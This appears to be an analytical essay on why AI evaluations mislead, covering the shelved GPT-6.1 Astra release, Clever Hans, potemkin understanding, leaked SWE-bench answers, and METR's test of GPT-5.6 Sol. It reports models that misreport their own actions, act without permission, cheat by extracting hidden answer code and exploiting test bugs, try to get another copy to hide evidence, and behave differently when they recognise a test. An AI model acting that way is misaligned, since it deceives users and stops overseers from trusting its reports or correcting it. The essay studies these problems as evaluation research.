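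If evaluators suspect that a problem arises in particular situations, they can concentrate their trials there. In this example, 1,000 tasks with a broken tool would produce about 500 false reports. If they produced none, the upper bound on the rate of false reports in those situations would be 0.3%. Since tools break in 0.2% of uses, that is at most about six false reports per million uses. This bound is much tighter than the same number of ordinary trials would give, but it covers only false reports that follow a tool failure, and it depends on the evaluators' estimate of how often tools fail.

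Evaluators can also try to forecast rare behaviour from a smaller sample. If they can see the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words, they can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose an evaluator does this for 1,000 prompts chosen at random from ordinary use. The probability exceeds one in a million for 100 prompts, one in 100,000 for 10, and one in 10,000 for just one. Each tenfold rise in the threshold leaves a tenth as many prompts. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in a million has at least a 10% chance of producing the answer.

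Running the 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have produced no example of the behaviour. The forecast uses more of the available information, but it extends a pattern well beyond the prompts that established it, where the pattern might not hold. A harmful answer can also take many forms, so the probability of one wording may be much lower than the probability of the harm. The method works better for a specific sentence than for a long series of tool actions.

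### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra based on evidence of this kind (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA). The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

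Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* didn't name.

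These accounts don't include rates of deception, numbers of trials or passing standards, or information about how closely the tests resembled ordinary use. A reader therefore can't tell whether the model misreported its actions in one task in ten or one in ten thousand, or how much it differed from its predecessor.

It is easier to compare a model with its predecessor than to estimate how often it does something in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the older model misreported its work in 10 of 1,000 trials and the newer one in 30. The difference of 2 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models faced the same tasks, this would be good evidence that the newer one is worse on tasks of that kind, even if neither figure is close to the rate in ordinary use. It takes less evidence to justify delaying a release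 than to justify going ahead, because 30 false reports show that the model does misreport its work, while a test that found none would still leave open how often it might.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model also improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. This fits the idea of a band, because a model can be so unpersistent that it abandons the work or so persistent that it carries on when it should have asked.

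But persistence and respect for permission may be separate propensities rather than opposite ends of one, in which case a developer could improve both. Evaluators could test this by giving models some tasks that are hard but need no further permission, and others that are easy but require the model to stop and ask. If training made a model persist longer on the first kind without overstepping more often on the second, OpenAI would not have to give up some of one propensity to get more of the other.

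## How many passed tests can mislead together

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, the horse who seemed to do arithmetic, also passed many other tests. He answered questions about written words, dates, playing cards and music, mostly by tapping a hoof, even when his owner, Mr von Osten, was away. A single shortcut explained his successes in every subject.

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes his main control, which was to ask questions that nobody present could answer. He held up a card whose number only the horse, Hans, could see, then repeated the test with a number the questioner knew. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

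| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of question, so tiredness or bad temper couldn't explain the difference. He then used large blinders to find out which sense Hans relied on. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in only two of the 35 in which he couldn't. Hans wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort wasn't the cause. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners jerked their heads up very slightly, without meaning to, when Hans reached the right number of taps.

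An earlier series of 108 tests with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of them, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of these right. Von Osten counted such cases as tests without sight. Counted that way, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 tests without sight, or 53%, and seemed not to need his eyes.

Von Osten theorized that Hans could hear questions spoken silently in the mind. When he blocked the horse's ears, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, and when he let sound through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated the experiment and got correct answers with the ears blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. A horse that responds to its questioner's movements may well confirm whatever the questioner expects.

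Sending the owner away was a sensible control against deliberate signalling by him, but the questioner who took his place also knew the answers. Testing the horse on more subjects wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the questioner's head moved in the same way whether the answer was a sum or a musical note. The testers could have found it at the start by showing the horse a card that the questioner hadn't seen.

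### Exams written for people

Pfungst suspected a particular shortcut and could remove it. An exam can also mislead when nobody suspects a problem, if the test-taker misunderstands the subject in ways the examiners never had to consider.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin with why short exams work for people. There are endless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people make only a few of the possible mistakes, such as thinking that the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, so that f(x) is 1 if they count x as a valid case and 0 if they don't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

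f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*.

A person who answers all the questions in a keystone correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding of it would produce all the right answers. The inference fails for a language model whose interpretation lies outside F_h, the set of ways humans might interpret the concept, because the model can get every keystone question right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

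To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which is reported as a 55% failure rate because the researchers doubled the figure so that guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

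*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. This gap is serious because the argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't measure how often people fail these tasks. If people who could define the concepts misclassified 15% of the examples, the models' 28% would look much less alien. The post also objects that the doubling inflates the results, but it halves all three rates when the researchers had doubled only the one for classification, so its correction doesn't apply to the two figures of 40%.

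Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well as give a correct definition, but models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further examples.

They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%, so this kind of incoherence varies between language models. Those models are old now, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones.

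The simplest control is to test whether a model can apply a concept as well as recall it, which many benchmarks hardly do. *KLEAR* (2026) found that 61.1% of 7,340 questions in existing Korean benchmarks required only recall. Failures to apply knowledge made up 21.1% of the wrong answers to those questions, and 44.0% of the wrong answers to the questions that required the most application. The two groups also require different knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of application. *KLEAR* therefore builds sets of questions that require the same knowledge but different amounts of application.

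### Understanding other minds

Early claims that language models understand other minds also relied on tests designed for people. Voudouris describes a story in which a character sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. Several models correctly answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. When other researchers made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the models still answered that she would expect chocolate. Even extra blank spaces in the prompt could change their answers. The models may have passed the original test because their training data contained similar stories, or because they tended to repeat the label.

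A model might fail a control like the transparent bag because it doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, even if it can keep track of beliefs. Asking it whether the character can see the popcorn would help separate this explanation from an inability to track beliefs.

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a long dispute among psychologists over whether babies prefer helpful characters. In 2007, researchers showed babies one puppet helping another up a hill and a third pushing it down. Nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and controls ruled out a simple liking for upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they changed which scenes had the bounce, the babies' choices followed it. The original study's first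 author replied that the new scenes might have made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, 37 laboratories that had repeated the original experiment with many more babies reported no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of back-and-forth is too rare in AI evaluation.

More recent work on language models has shifted from testing whether they pass false-belief tests to examining what their total scores hide. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) separates recognising what someone believes from using that belief to work out what follows, and finds that total scores on four benchmarks hide a gap between the two. Giving models related questions and answers closed much of the gap without further training, so the ability seems to have been latent in many cases. But models that got better at predicting behaviour sometimes got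 worse at questions of judgment.

All of these models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show whether the largest current models have the same gap. An evaluator can check for it with little extra work by reporting results for the two kinds of question separately.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Memorised answers, the mimics described in the second section, are a more familiar danger, and they can be hard to detect even when evaluators look for them. Developers treated rising scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 coding problems, as evidence that models were getting better at software engineering. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) argued against continuing to do this because faulty tests were rejecting correct solutions and models had seen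 some of the answers during training.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

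OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and all the other tests were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, compared with the best reported score at the time of 80.9%.

These problems also gave OpenAI a way to notice leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, but this requirement wasn't clear from the description. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the software's developers might have added `edit_only` around version 4.1, which is information from the release notes. A pass on a question like this is better evidence of prior exposure than of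 skill. Evaluators could include a few unsolvable questions to detect leaked answers.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it might have given something away, but for the strongest cases OpenAI had another model check that it hadn't revealed too much.

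OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark instead of real improvement. That may be true, but the conclusion doesn't include an estimate of how many points exposure adds, and a model that remembers a solution might have been able to work it out anyway. Comparing these scores with scores on privately written problems of similar difficulty would give a better idea of the effect of exposure. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so both problems could be large even when the total looks plausible.

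### Scoring the same runs in different ways

Even when the questions are sound and the tasks are new to the model, the result may depend on what the evaluator counts as a pass. METR (2026) estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It used forbidden methods or exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

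| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves one of five long tasks properly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

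Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checks, which is relevant to someone worried about what it might do to a real computer system. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated is closest to Harding and Sharadin's idea of judging a capability only by genuine attempts, but a model may be most likely to cheat on the tasks it can't do, in which case the remaining attempts overstate its ability.

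METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That seems reasonable, but it means METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion. Deciding in advance how to count cheating would have prevented anyone from choosing whichever figure was convenient afterwards, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model could do the long tasks without cheating. To find that out, METR would need to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

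Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, since the first includes another model's answers and the second marks as failures questions that Fable 5 may have been able to answer.

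### Systems that recognise a test or know the criteria

Some language models can apparently tell when they are being tested, and their results then describe how they behave when they think someone is checking. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never deceives anyone in those, but deceives people in 5% of all other conversations, including the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers will observe a deception rate of 1%, while users whose conversations it never mistakes for tests will face a rate of 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

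METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but it gives no rate that could be used in such a calculation. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught it, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably be noticed too. This is weak reassurance if a model tries to hide what it does, and the incidents OpenAI reported include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR recognises this problem and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

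Training can undermine a test result even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Developers design models to do well on particular benchmarks, which *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares to coaching people for exams. Training data may have the same effect on tests of feeling without anyone intending it, because people have written so much about what they feel and what convinces them that others have feelings.

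Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the *gaming problem* in an essay republished by YFile (2023), a university news site. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer it was afraid of being turned off. The engineer came to believe it could feel. Such a statement from a person is evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of feelings that people had found believable, so we would expect such statements from it whether or not it felt anything.

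Bodily signs have the same weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors that makes a pained face when someone presses too hard. To do this, it only has to register the pressure and produce a programmed expression. According to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, an adaptation of a later book by Birch, criteria stop being reliable once systems widely game them.

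Andrews and Birch see no such problem with octopuses and crabs. An octopus that tends its wounds and seeks out places where it has had pain relief didn't learn to do so by reading about pain, and nobody built it to imitate people. Markers that together make a good case for feeling in an octopus may therefore be very weak evidence of feeling in a language model that describes them all. Andrews and Birch would make an exception for a machine that copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron, because it would share the animal's organisation rather than imitate its behaviour.

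The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed, as a control, testing only systems that have had no access to information about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that this is difficult with language models, because a model that had never encountered talk of consciousness presumably wouldn't understand the questions, and one that had could be repeating what it had read. Andrews and Birch instead want markers based on how a system works inside, but they think theories built on human evidence can't supply these yet. They suggest looking for features shared by animals in which feeling evolved independently.

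If the gaming problem explains a model's answer, that answer isn't evidence that the model lacks feelings either. A developer can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them, so a denial may tell us as little as a claim.

### Choosing tests after seeing the results

Even when every test is sound, a set of passes can also mislead if someone has chosen which results to show. Suppose a system with some property passes each of 20 independent tests with probability 0.9, and a system without it passes each with probability 0.3. A system without the property would typically pass six of them. A reader who sees only those six passes will multiply the odds of the property by 3⁶, or 729. Each of the 14 failures divides the odds by 7, so a reader who sees all 20 results should divide the odds by about 930 million.

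Selective reporting can mislead even when a model has few outright failures to hide. If two equally good models each lead on 10 of 20 benchmarks, each developer can publish a table in which its own model scores higher on every benchmark.

The scores that developers do publish may still be accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own test results and found no significant differences. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The standard errors were two or three percentage points, so the comparison would probably miss a small exaggeration. It also can't show whether a developer left out a different benchmark on which its model did badly.

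Outside evaluators don't entirely solve the problem. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's review and approval before publishing its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Researchers can fool themselves in the same way. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) studies whether an AI system's compressed memories preserve how certain a claim was. An experiment with ten claims found no effect, so the researchers wrote fifty more, which produced the main result. They acknowledge that people who have just learned that the result depends on the choice of claims may unintentionally write claims that produce the result they want. They then wrote another sixty to the same specification and published them, with a prediction and a rule for judging it, before running any model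 on them. They also had a person label a sample of the earlier memories without knowing which experimental condition each came from. This removed a possible source of bias, much as Pfungst had done by keeping the answer from the questioner.

A developer could publish a list of tests and passing standards before testing a new model, then report every result. It might still train the model to do well on those tests. To guard against both selective reporting and coaching, someone else would have to keep the questions private until the model was finished.
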